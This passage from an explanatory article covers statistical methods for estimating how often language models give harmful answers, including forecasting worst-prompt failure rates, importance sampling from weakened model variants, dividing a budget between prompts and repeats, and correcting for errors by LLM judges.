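The slope a is negative, so the score rises with log n. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p shrinks as a power of n.

Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it falls by another third at 10,000 prompts, to 2.67, which is a failure probability of about 0.2%. At 100,000 prompts it is 1.78, and the worst prompt fails about 1.7% of the time. An evaluator can make this forecast without having seen any failures.

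For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They split these into test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecast of the worst prompt's failure probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

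The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude in a more realistic test, where Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. But a rate measured from 100 to 500 responses is either zero or at least 0.2%, which leaves much less room for large errors than in the main test, where the calculated probabilities were tiny.

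The forecast assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The evaluator can't check this from the test data, because it depends on prompts they haven't seen. After release, a violation would show up as live prompts with failure probabilities above the forecast for that volume of traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability during deployment and updating the forecast.

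The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. An evaluator can check this by plotting the scores and looking for a bend, or by refitting the line without the top one or two. A forecast that moves by orders of magnitude when one prompt is removed isn't reliable. The evaluator can also forecast the maximum score of the full test set from a random tenth of it, but this tests the line only within the range of the data. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes forecasts for millions of queries. However, the largest simulated deployment in the paper had 500,000 queries, which it reached by reusing prompts.

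### Sampling from a less safe variant

Importance sampling addresses a narrower question, which is how often one particular request draws a harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample k responses from a variant of the model with weakened safeguards. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model relative to its probability under the variant:

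estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · P_original(x) / P_variant(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 if not. Both probabilities can be calculated because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

Suppose a model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times, and a less safe variant does so half the time. If every harmful text is 5,000 times less likely under the original model than under the variant, we give each one a weight of 1/5,000. A thousand responses from the variant contain about 500 harmful ones, so the estimate for the original is 500 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand responses from the original would contain no failures 90% of the time.

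Angell and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests. They found that single responses are a poor guide. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely word, 1.6% of requests drew a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, 74.0% drew at least one. Their importance-sampling estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

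The evidence for that last figure is weaker than the evidence for the overall saving. At a rate of one in 10,000, the reference set of 10,000 direct responses contains one failure on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison. The comparison is more informative at a rate of one in 1,000, where the reference set has about ten failures.

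The method is unbiased only if the variant can produce every harmful response that the original can. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this formally by blending some of the original model into the variant, but a possible response may still never appear in 1,000 samples. If the original's rare failures are mostly bad medical advice and the variant's are mostly abuse, the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally, bad medical advice will appear in the sample with a very large weight and make the estimate jump.

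Uneven weights are therefore a warning sign, as are large differences between repeated runs. Evaluators can measure the unevenness with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each harmful response. It equals the number of harmful responses when all the weights are equal, and falls toward one when one response has nearly all the weight. The weights can still look even when a whole type of failure never appears. To find that type, evaluators need a differently constructed variant or a large direct sample for a few requests.

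Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, reran Angell and colleagues' estimator on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 responses per run. For three categories of harm, the average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, with effective sample sizes of 5.9, 4.7 and 1.0. This is a weaker test of the method than it seems, because in the first two categories the supposedly less safe variant gave harmful responses less often than the original did (2.3% against 2.6%, and 1.9% against 3.8%), so using it couldn't have reduced the number of samples needed. An evaluator can catch this problem by comparing the two models' raw failure rates before calculating any weights.

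Liu and colleagues' rerun is more persuasive about the effect of changing the definition of failure. On a tiny story-writing model, they reused samples drawn for a strict definition of toxic text to estimate the rate under broader definitions. The importance-sampling estimates were 20% to 58% too low because the samples concentrated on text that met the original definition. Their own method avoids this by sampling only from the original model. It pauses partway through a batch of responses, copies the promising ones, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights to compensate. But for an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, even the best versions of the method gave estimates whose standard deviation across runs was larger than that probability.

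The evaluator can also extrapolate from the less safe variant without using weights. This involves blending the two models' next-token scores in several proportions, measuring the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extending the trend to the unblended original. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, the logarithm of the failure rate followed a roughly straight line once the rate was below 50%. Among prompts with no failures in 100 responses, the method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times as many responses at separating prompts that fail at least once in 100,000 responses from those that don't. This saving applies to sorting prompts into two groups, and a method can sort well but still get the rates wrong. The method depends on the line staying straight all the way to the original model. The evaluator can test this by leaving out the measured blends closest to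 the original and checking whether the others predict them.

A precise rate for one request may also be a poor guide to the rates for close variations of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. In a subset of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original wordings produced at least one harmful answer in 100 responses, compared with 61% of the wordings with the highest estimates. An evaluator who wants a rate for a kind of request therefore has to sample many wordings.

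Both ways of using a less safe variant require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events from prompts and responses alone. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. The evaluator keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts, and repeats with a higher threshold. If each step keeps the worst tenth, four steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. They applied this to excessively long and repetitive responses rather than harmful ones, using as few as 200 model calls. The prompts come from an artificial distribution they built with a separate language model, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour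 occurs in deployment.

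## Dividing a budget between new prompts and repeated responses

An evaluator who can pay for 200 responses could send 200 different requests once each or 40 requests five times each. Both tests give a count out of 200, but the second provides less information about requests of that kind in general. If a request for help forging a signature drew a harmful answer the first time, it is more likely than the average request to draw one again, so the later responses partly repeat the information from the first.

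### Variance between and within prompts

Let θ again be the probability that the model's response to a particular prompt is a failure, and p the average of θ over the wider kind of prompt. The variance of one scored response has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

Var(θ) is the variance between prompts, which exists because some prompts are riskier than others. E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance within prompts, the average over prompts of the variation caused by the model's random choice of words. With M prompts drawn at random and K independent responses to each, the standard error of the observed rate is

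SE = √( Var(θ)/M + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(MK) )

Repeats reduce only the second term, while new prompts reduce both.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, the same as the invented Model A's observed rate, and half of the variance is between prompts. This would happen if two requests in every eleven drew a harmful answer 55% of the time and the rest never did. The standard errors are then:

| Prompts | Responses to each | Standard error |
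|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 4.7 points |
| 40 | 5 | 3.7 points |
| 40 | unlimited | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points |

An evaluator who treated 40 prompts answered five times as 200 independent trials would report a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 3.7. By the normal approximation, the resulting nominal 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 74% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects this by averaging the K scores for each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those M averages by √M.

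The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs. It is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent responses would give. For K responses to every prompt,

design effect = 1 + (K − 1)ρ, with ρ = Var(θ) / p(1 − p)

Here ρ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts, which is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. With ρ = 0.5 and K = 5, the design effect is 3, so the 200 responses give about as much precision as 67 independent ones. As K increases, this effective sample size approaches M/ρ, or 80, so repeating these 40 prompts can't estimate the wider rate more precisely than sending 80 different prompts once each.

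The value of ρ depends on the model and the prompts. Miller works through a case where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. Compared with one response per question, two responses then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Harmful requests to a well-trained model probably have a higher ρ. In responses collected by Kher and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was above 95% for 95 of 100 harmful prompts and near zero for one of the other five.

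A pilot with two responses per prompt gives a rough estimate of ρ. The variance within prompts is estimated by taking the share of prompts whose two labels disagree and halving it. In the 10% example, about 9% of prompts would disagree, which is only three or four out of 40, so a pilot of this size can do little more than tell a high ρ from a low one.

Prompts also cost money. If writing and checking a prompt costs c times as much as generating and judging a response, the standard error for a fixed budget is lowest at about

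K = √( c · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

With c = 25 and ρ = 0.5, the best choice is five responses per prompt. The budget for 40 prompts answered five times each would cover only 46 prompts answered once, which would raise the standard error from 3.7 to 4.4 points. When prompts are cheap, such as requests sampled from an existing pool, the formula gives a K near or below one, so sending each prompt once is best.

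Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variance within prompts, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Consider a true/false test where the probabilities of a correct answer are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one response was already 1/4, so it doesn't fall, and repeated responses can no longer reduce it. Temperature zero can also change the average score. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

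Repeats are more valuable for comparing two models on the same prompts, because much of the difference in difficulty between prompts affects both models and cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the remaining variation for many pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found that most of it usually came from differences between responses to the same question. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the models' randomness.

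### Near-duplicate prompts

Responses to rewordings of one template are correlated in the same way as repeated responses to one prompt, though usually less strongly. If the invented Model A's 40 requests were five rewordings of each of eight templates, and responses to two rewordings of the same template had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would again be 3. The 40 responses would give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the standard error would be 8.2 points instead of 4.7.

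Clustered standard errors allow for this without requiring a value for ρ. The evaluator puts related responses in the same cluster and calculates

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ (x_c − n_c · p̂)² )

where x_c is the number of failures among the n_c responses in cluster c, and the sum runs over clusters. When failures concentrate in a few clusters, the differences x_c − n_c · p̂ are large and so is the standard error. The formula also handles repeated responses if each prompt is treated as a cluster.

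Miller applied clustered standard errors to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, so those 2,500 answers gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. The effect was also modest in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models. Its 1,200 pairs of proposals came from 200 groups, and the pairs within each group shared the same background literature. Resampling whole groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models.

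The tests that Miller analysed have hundreds of clusters. With only a few clusters, the clustered standard error is a noisy estimate. Suppose again that the invented Model A's 40 requests came from eight templates. If all four failures came from one template, the clustered standard error is 9.4 points. If they came from four different templates, it is 3.5 points, less than the 4.7 points from ignoring the clusters. An evaluator who saw the second result might conclude that clustering had improved the precision, when the failures had happened to be spread across different templates.

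Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered errors on simulated evaluations where each group of questions had its own success rate, varying around an overall rate. In small sets, clustered intervals contained the overall rate less often than they should. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size. It draws many candidate pairs of an overall rate and a degree of variation between groups, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of successes in every group, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted overall rates as its interval. The true values were drawn from the method's own prior, as in their simulations of independent questions. This favours the Bayesian method but doesn't explain why the clustered intervals failed. With only eight templates, writing more will improve the estimate more than any choice of formula.

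Templates, wordings and random responses can all contribute variance at once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out a three-level structure for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. It has scenarios, instances of each scenario, and samples of each instance. For T templates with M wordings each and K responses to each wording, the variance of the average is

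V_template/T + V_wording/(TM) + V_response/(TMK)

Every term has T in its denominator, so adding templates reduces all three. Adding wordings reduces only the second and third terms, and adding responses reduces only the third.

### When repeats are the right purchase

An average over many prompts can hide one prompt on which the model fails every time. If a user can find that prompt and send it again, the evaluator may care more about the worst prompt's failure rate, or about how many prompts have a failure rate above some limit, than about the average. One response per prompt can't measure either, because a single failure doesn't show whether the model fails on that prompt 5% or 95% of the time.

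Repeating each prompt only a few times can also make some prompts look worse than they are. Suppose all 40 prompts have a failure rate of exactly 10%, and the evaluator collects five responses to each. In 97% of such tests, at least one prompt will fail two or more times, so the worst prompt will have an observed failure rate of 40% or higher. The evaluator should recheck a prompt selected this way using only new responses, excluding those that led to its selection.

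A 5% bound requires 59 failure-free responses for each prompt, so 40 prompts require at least 2,360 responses. Kher and colleagues reduce the number of responses needed by deciding after each one which prompt to send next. They count the prompts whose probability of producing a desired outcome, such as refusing a harmful request, exceeds a threshold.

Each prompt's Beta posterior gives the probability γ that its refusal rate is below the threshold. The prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. This term is largest when γ is one half and close to zero when γ is near zero or one. Before each new response, the algorithm picks the prompt for which one more response is expected to reduce this term the most. With a threshold of 80%, a prompt that the model has refused 15 times out of 20 therefore gets more of the remaining budget than one it has refused 20 times out of 20, which needs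 few further responses.

Kher and colleagues compared this "greedy" rule with cycling through the prompts in order. They tested both on two agent benchmarks, using 27 web-search questions from GAIA and 15 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The greedy rule needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on average. Thompson sampling, a variant that adds some random exploration, was slightly less efficient.

These savings measure how quickly each method approached the estimate it would reach after using all 20 stored runs per task. Kher and colleagues also compared both methods with a plain count of the tasks whose observed success rate was above the threshold. By that measure, cycling's average error after ten runs per task was only 1.11 times the greedy rule's on GAIA and 1.02 times on ALFWorld. They point out that the plain count is also noisy with 20 runs per task. The greedy rule therefore reaches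 its 20-run estimate sooner, but that estimate may still be inaccurate.

On the 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, the greedy rule saved nothing over cycling through the prompts at a threshold of 95%. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all of them nearly every time, but showing that a refusal rate is above 95% takes many responses, even if every one is a refusal. Almost every prompt therefore needed about the same large number of responses, which cycling already provides. Adaptive sampling helps least at this high threshold, which safety evaluators often want. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the saving was between 54% and 84%. Just 14 refusals in a row show with 95% confidence that a refusal rate is above 80%, so the algorithm could soon stop sampling most prompts and concentrate on the uncertain ones.

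Given the repeated responses, there was a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the 100 prompts less than 2% of the time. Anyone who sent such a prompt would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt, which the average refusal rate would not have shown.

Adaptive sampling collects more responses to the uncertain prompts, so total failures divided by total responses is no longer a usable failure rate. The evaluator has to estimate a rate for each prompt and average those rates. The results also apply only to the fixed set of prompts, and Kher and colleagues leave generalising to new prompts for future work.

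### Modelling the prompts together

A statistical model can estimate the variation between and within prompts from the same data. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models in their February 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as NIST AI 800-3. In its simplest form, such a model describes the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), as a sum:

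log-odds = ability of the model + easiness of the question

The easiness values are treated as draws from a normal distribution. Averaging the predicted probabilities over that distribution gives an estimate for the wider population of similar questions.

Keller and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the wider population of questions, the mixed model gave about the same scores as simple averages, with the narrowest intervals. Averaging several responses per question gave the next narrowest intervals, and the ordinary formula gave the widest. For the fixed benchmark, the ordinary formula's intervals were too wide because they included uncertainty from sampling questions, even though the questions were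 fixed.

Evaluators can also use the split between the two sources of variance to decide how to spend their budget. The tested models scored about 83% on both of two reasoning tasks. They were fairly consistent on each question in the first task, which asks about small tables of data, but their results differed more from question to question. In the second task, which asks whether arguments are logically valid, they were less consistent on each question and their results differed less between questions. Repeats would therefore help more on the logic task, and new questions would help more on the tables task. An evaluator could not work this out from the two averages alone.

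The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Harmful requests may not fit the normal curve, since an AI model might almost always refuse 95 out of 100 and almost always comply with the other five. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways of checking their assumptions, but 40 prompts with one response each provide very little data for doing so.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compared four methods of estimating uncertainty. Ordinary confidence intervals and a bootstrap of single items ignore grouping. A cluster bootstrap accounts for it by resampling whole groups with everything in them. The fourth method, a Bayesian version of the mixed model, also accounts for grouping. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes a hierarchical bootstrap,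 which also allows for random variation inside each group, as more conservative than the cluster bootstrap.

On question-answering and agent benchmarks, the methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap avoided that problem, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The Bayesian model was less biased on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable on the agent benchmark, where its estimate of the effect of reasoning effort was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. The agent result is weaker evidence than the question-answering one, because a model that pulls its estimates strongly toward a common average will be stable even if that average is wrong. The study's code is part of HiBayES, an open-source package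 for fitting such models.

A simpler model is enough when there is one AI system and a few responses to each prompt. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, assume that the success probabilities of different tasks follow a Beta distribution or a mixture of up to four. They fit the mixture to the observed counts and use it to predict results over more attempts than they made. The same approach could estimate the chance that a prompt draws at least one harmful answer in k attempts, which matters when users can retry:

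average over prompts of 1 − (1 − θ)^k

Using each prompt's observed rate in this formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because a prompt with no failures in five responses counts as one that would never fail in 60.

Tironi and colleagues tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They used five attempts to predict the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60. On two collections of competition mathematics, the mixture reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points and from 14.8 to 6.6. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the error fell from 13.7 to 1.4, but a single Beta distribution was enough for every model, so this improvement didn't require a mixture. Direct counting was more accurate when there were already at least as many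 attempts as the target number, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it in that case.

They also calculated 95% intervals for 20 models on a 30-task mathematics benchmark, again from five attempts per task. All the intervals contained the result from the full 80 attempts, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. Containing that result is an easy test to pass, because the intervals allow for a different choice of tasks while the 80-attempt results use the same 30 tasks.

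All of these tests used reasoning problems. Predictions about rare harmful answers would depend more heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. In the 10% example, two prompts in eleven fail 55% of the time and the others never fail. A Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution has the same average and the same variance between prompts, but many of its prompts have small failure rates above zero. With five responses per prompt, about seven of 40 prompts would show at least one failure in the original example, compared with about eight under the Beta distribution. With 60 responses per prompt, 18% of prompts would show at least one failure in the original example, compared with 38% under the Beta distribution. The number of failures per prompt also helps somewhat in telling which distribution is right, but seven or eight prompts with failures are too few to settle it.

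## Correcting for mistakes by the judge

The standard errors and intervals so far assume that the judge labels every response correctly. Sending more prompts doesn't lower the judge's error rate, so a large test with a poor judge can produce a narrow interval around the wrong failure rate.

Two probabilities describe the judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a failure, and specificity is the probability that it passes an acceptable response. A response counts as a failure here if careful human labellers would call it one. Their judgement is imperfect but usually the best standard available.

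Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and 2% of a model's responses are failures. Of 1,000 responses, 20 are failures, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 3% of the 980 acceptable responses, which is about 29. The judge therefore flags 4.7% of all responses, more than twice the true failure rate, and most of its flags are false alarms. There are 49 times as many acceptable responses as failures, so a 3% error rate on acceptable responses produces more errors than a 10% error rate on failures.

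*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's misses and false alarms cancel when the true failure rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For this judge, that rate is 23%. The judge overstates failure rates below 23% and understates those above it.

The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) made both kinds of error. Human labellers found harm in 146 of 5,000 decisions about model responses (2.9%). The grader flagged 303 (6.1%), of which 233 were false alarms, and missed 76 of the 146 harmful cases. An evaluator also can't assume a specificity of 97%, which means wrongly flagging only 3% of harmless cases. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. They wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations, and only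 one model had a rate as low as 3%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If we know the judge's error rates, we can work backwards from the rate it reports. Let p be the true failure rate, q the reported rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge's flags consist of caught failures and false alarms:

q = s · p + (1 − c) · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

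p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

The numerator subtracts the share of responses the judge would flag if there were no failures. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose this judge flagged 4 of the invented Model A's 40 responses. The corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87, or 8.0%.

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the judge flags less than 3% of the responses. With 40 responses, that means one flag or none, and no flags gives −3.4%. For a model with a true rate of 2%, the corrected rate would be negative in 43% of tests. This happens because the formula subtracts the judge's average number of false alarms, and the judge happened to raise fewer than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often different reviews of a paper overlap,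 replaces negative values with zero. That makes sense for a single published figure. An evaluator who plans to average corrected rates over several categories should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero raises the average.

The correction can't recover failures when the judge raises no flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate for that batch is zero or less, whatever specificity we assume.

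### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labelled. Suppose the 97% specificity came from 100 responses that people labelled acceptable. The Wilson interval is 91.5% to 99.0%, and Model A's corrected rate would be 1.9% at the lower end and 10.1% at the upper end. With fewer labels, the correction can become useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

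The interval for the corrected rate therefore has to include this uncertainty. If m₁ known failures and m₀ known acceptable responses supply the estimates of s and c, the standard error is approximately

SE = √( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s + c − 1)

When failures are rare, p² is close to zero and (1 − p)² is close to one, so uncertainty about specificity matters most. For the invented Model A, suppose we estimate the judge's sensitivity from 50 known failures and its specificity from 100 acceptable responses. The correction then raises the standard error from 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' interval, which also adjusts for small counts, runs from 0% to 23.9%, compared with 4.0% to 23.1% for the uncorrected Wilson interval.

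Most of Model A's uncertainty still comes from having only 40 prompts. With 40 flags in 400 prompts, the corrected standard error would be 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 uncorrected, and adding prompts could never bring it below 1.8. At that stage, more human labels would be more useful than more prompts.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating sensitivity from specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for any predictions made by a machine-learning system. Suppose an evaluator has 1,200 responses from another invented model:

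1. The judge labels all 1,200 responses and flags 56.
2. The evaluator picks 200 at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's labels.
3. The people find four failures among the 200. The judge caught three of these and also flagged six acceptable responses, so its rate is too high by (6 − 1)/200, or 2.5 points.
4. The judge flagged 47 of the other 1,000 responses. Subtracting its average error gives 4.7% − 2.5%, or 2.2%.

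The estimate is right on average however the judge errs, provided the 200 are a random sample. It can still be noisier than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of several corrections. With 1,000 responses labelled by the judge alone, 200 labelled by both, a true rate of 2% and the same judge as before, their formulas give:

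| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 1.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 0.8 points |

The judge's false alarms are more common than the failures, so its average error is harder to estimate than the failure rate. More judge labels wouldn't help much, because even an unlimited number would leave the standard error of prediction-powered inference at 1.2 points.

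The refinement in *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.31. With that value, the 200 human labels give as much precision as about 275 would without the judge, which is a modest gain for a judge that sounds accurate.

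Arawjo built this refinement into evalstats, the package whose interval simulations appeared earlier, and uses the squared correlation between human and judge labels, ρ², to decide whether a judge is worth using. At a ρ² of 0.4, each human label counts for about as much as one and a half would without the judge. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge if it falls below 0.2. Arawjo also asks for at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per model or condition, though the package's usual minimum is 15, and rules out reusing labels that helped to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge would look more accurate on those than it is.

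These thresholds are useful, but ρ² depends on the failure rate as well as the judge. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.66 when 10% of responses are failures and only 0.33 when 2% are. An evaluator who validates a judge on a set with many harmful answers could therefore overestimate how much it will help on a model that rarely gives them.

### High agreement and spurious findings

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its labels as though people had produced them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no true difference, using judges with built-in biases, and counted how often a standard test on the raw labels reported a difference. The test was meant to do so 5% of the time. For pass-or-fail labels, false differences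 were less common when kappa was higher, but with one judge whose kappa was 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect", the test reported them about 37% of the time. For five-point ratings, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

The 37% depends on the biases that Arawjo chose to simulate, so it isn't an estimate for a typical judge. Judges with no bias kept to the intended 5%. The result does show that kappa can't rule the problem out. Kappa measures how often two raters agree on individual items, while a comparison depends on the difference between group averages. A small bias toward one group can shift that difference without changing kappa much.

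Arawjo also gives an example with real essays, in which six language models rated 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Arawjo averaged the models' scores and compared them with trained human ratings on a random sample of 30 essays per topic, finding agreement with a kappa of 0.66. A test on the models' average scores found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.00019, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about twice in 10,000 studies if the topics were equal. The same test on human ratings of all 860 essays gave a p-value of 0.47, which is no evidence of a difference. The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. The corrected test, which used the 30 human ratings per topic, gave a p-value of 0.31, so it also found no evidence of a difference.

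Arawjo then repeated the correction with 300 random samples of essays. The corrected test reported a difference in 5.0% of the samples, which suggests that the first result didn't depend on a lucky sample.

### Judge errors that differ between models

A comparison of two models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose both models fail 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures from each. Its specificity is 97% for the first model but 92% for the second, perhaps because the second discusses dangers at length before declining. The judge reports failure rates of 4.7% and 9.6%. If the evaluator corrects both with the first model's error rates, the results are 2.0% and 7.6%. The correction widens the false difference because dividing by J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

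In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember earlier interactions, human labellers checked 855 pairs of responses, one with memory and one without. They found 20.7% of the responses with memory unsafe and 9.7% of those without. The judge flagged 33.6% and 13.3%. Memory did make the responses less safe, but the judge's estimate of the effect was nearly twice the labellers' because it wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe responses with memory and only 4.5% of those without.

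Judge errors can also reverse the measured difference between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models increased these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were more than 90 points wide. Only PPI++ with human-labelled samples from each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, and its estimate was about three times the true gap.

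These judges were very poor at biology, with a J as low as 0.09 for Gemma 3, and a competent judge is unlikely to produce errors this large. A smaller error of the same kind appeared in mathematics, where the judges were better. The models were only 0.3 points apart there, but both judges' raw labels put Gemma 3 about four points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two values, with intervals. If that difference is clearly above or below zero, it rules out a shared correction. A difference near zero doesn't show that a shared correction is safe, since the mathematics comparison passed this check and the correction still produced a false difference between the models. Labelling a random sample from each model by hand costs twice as much but avoids assuming that one correction fits both.

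### Finding enough failures to label

A small random sample may contain almost no failures. At a true failure rate of 2%, a sample of 30 labels contains none 55% of the time. At 0.1%, even 200 labels contain none 82% of the time. Without any failures in the sample, the evaluator can't estimate the judge's sensitivity. If the judge agrees with the human labels on every item in the sample, prediction-powered inference makes no correction, as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the sample, one false alarm and one miss, so that the interval allows for some error by the judge.

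An evaluator could instead measure sensitivity on failures collected elsewhere. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this because the labelled set doesn't need to have the same failure rate as the test. But the judge must be equally good at spotting both sets of failures, and the collected ones may be more blatant than those in the test.

A better reply is to label suspected failures more often and then reweight them. If a response has probability π of being selected for human labelling, it counts as 1/π responses:

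estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ y/π

Here N is the number of responses in the full set, the sum runs over the labelled responses, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example with 1,200 responses, the evaluator could use the same 200 labels on all 56 flagged responses and a random 144 of the other 1,144. Each flagged response counts once, and each of the 144 counts about eight times. If people confirm 21 of the flags and find no failures among the 144, the estimate is 21/1,200, or 1.8%. One failure among the 144 would raise it to 2.4%.

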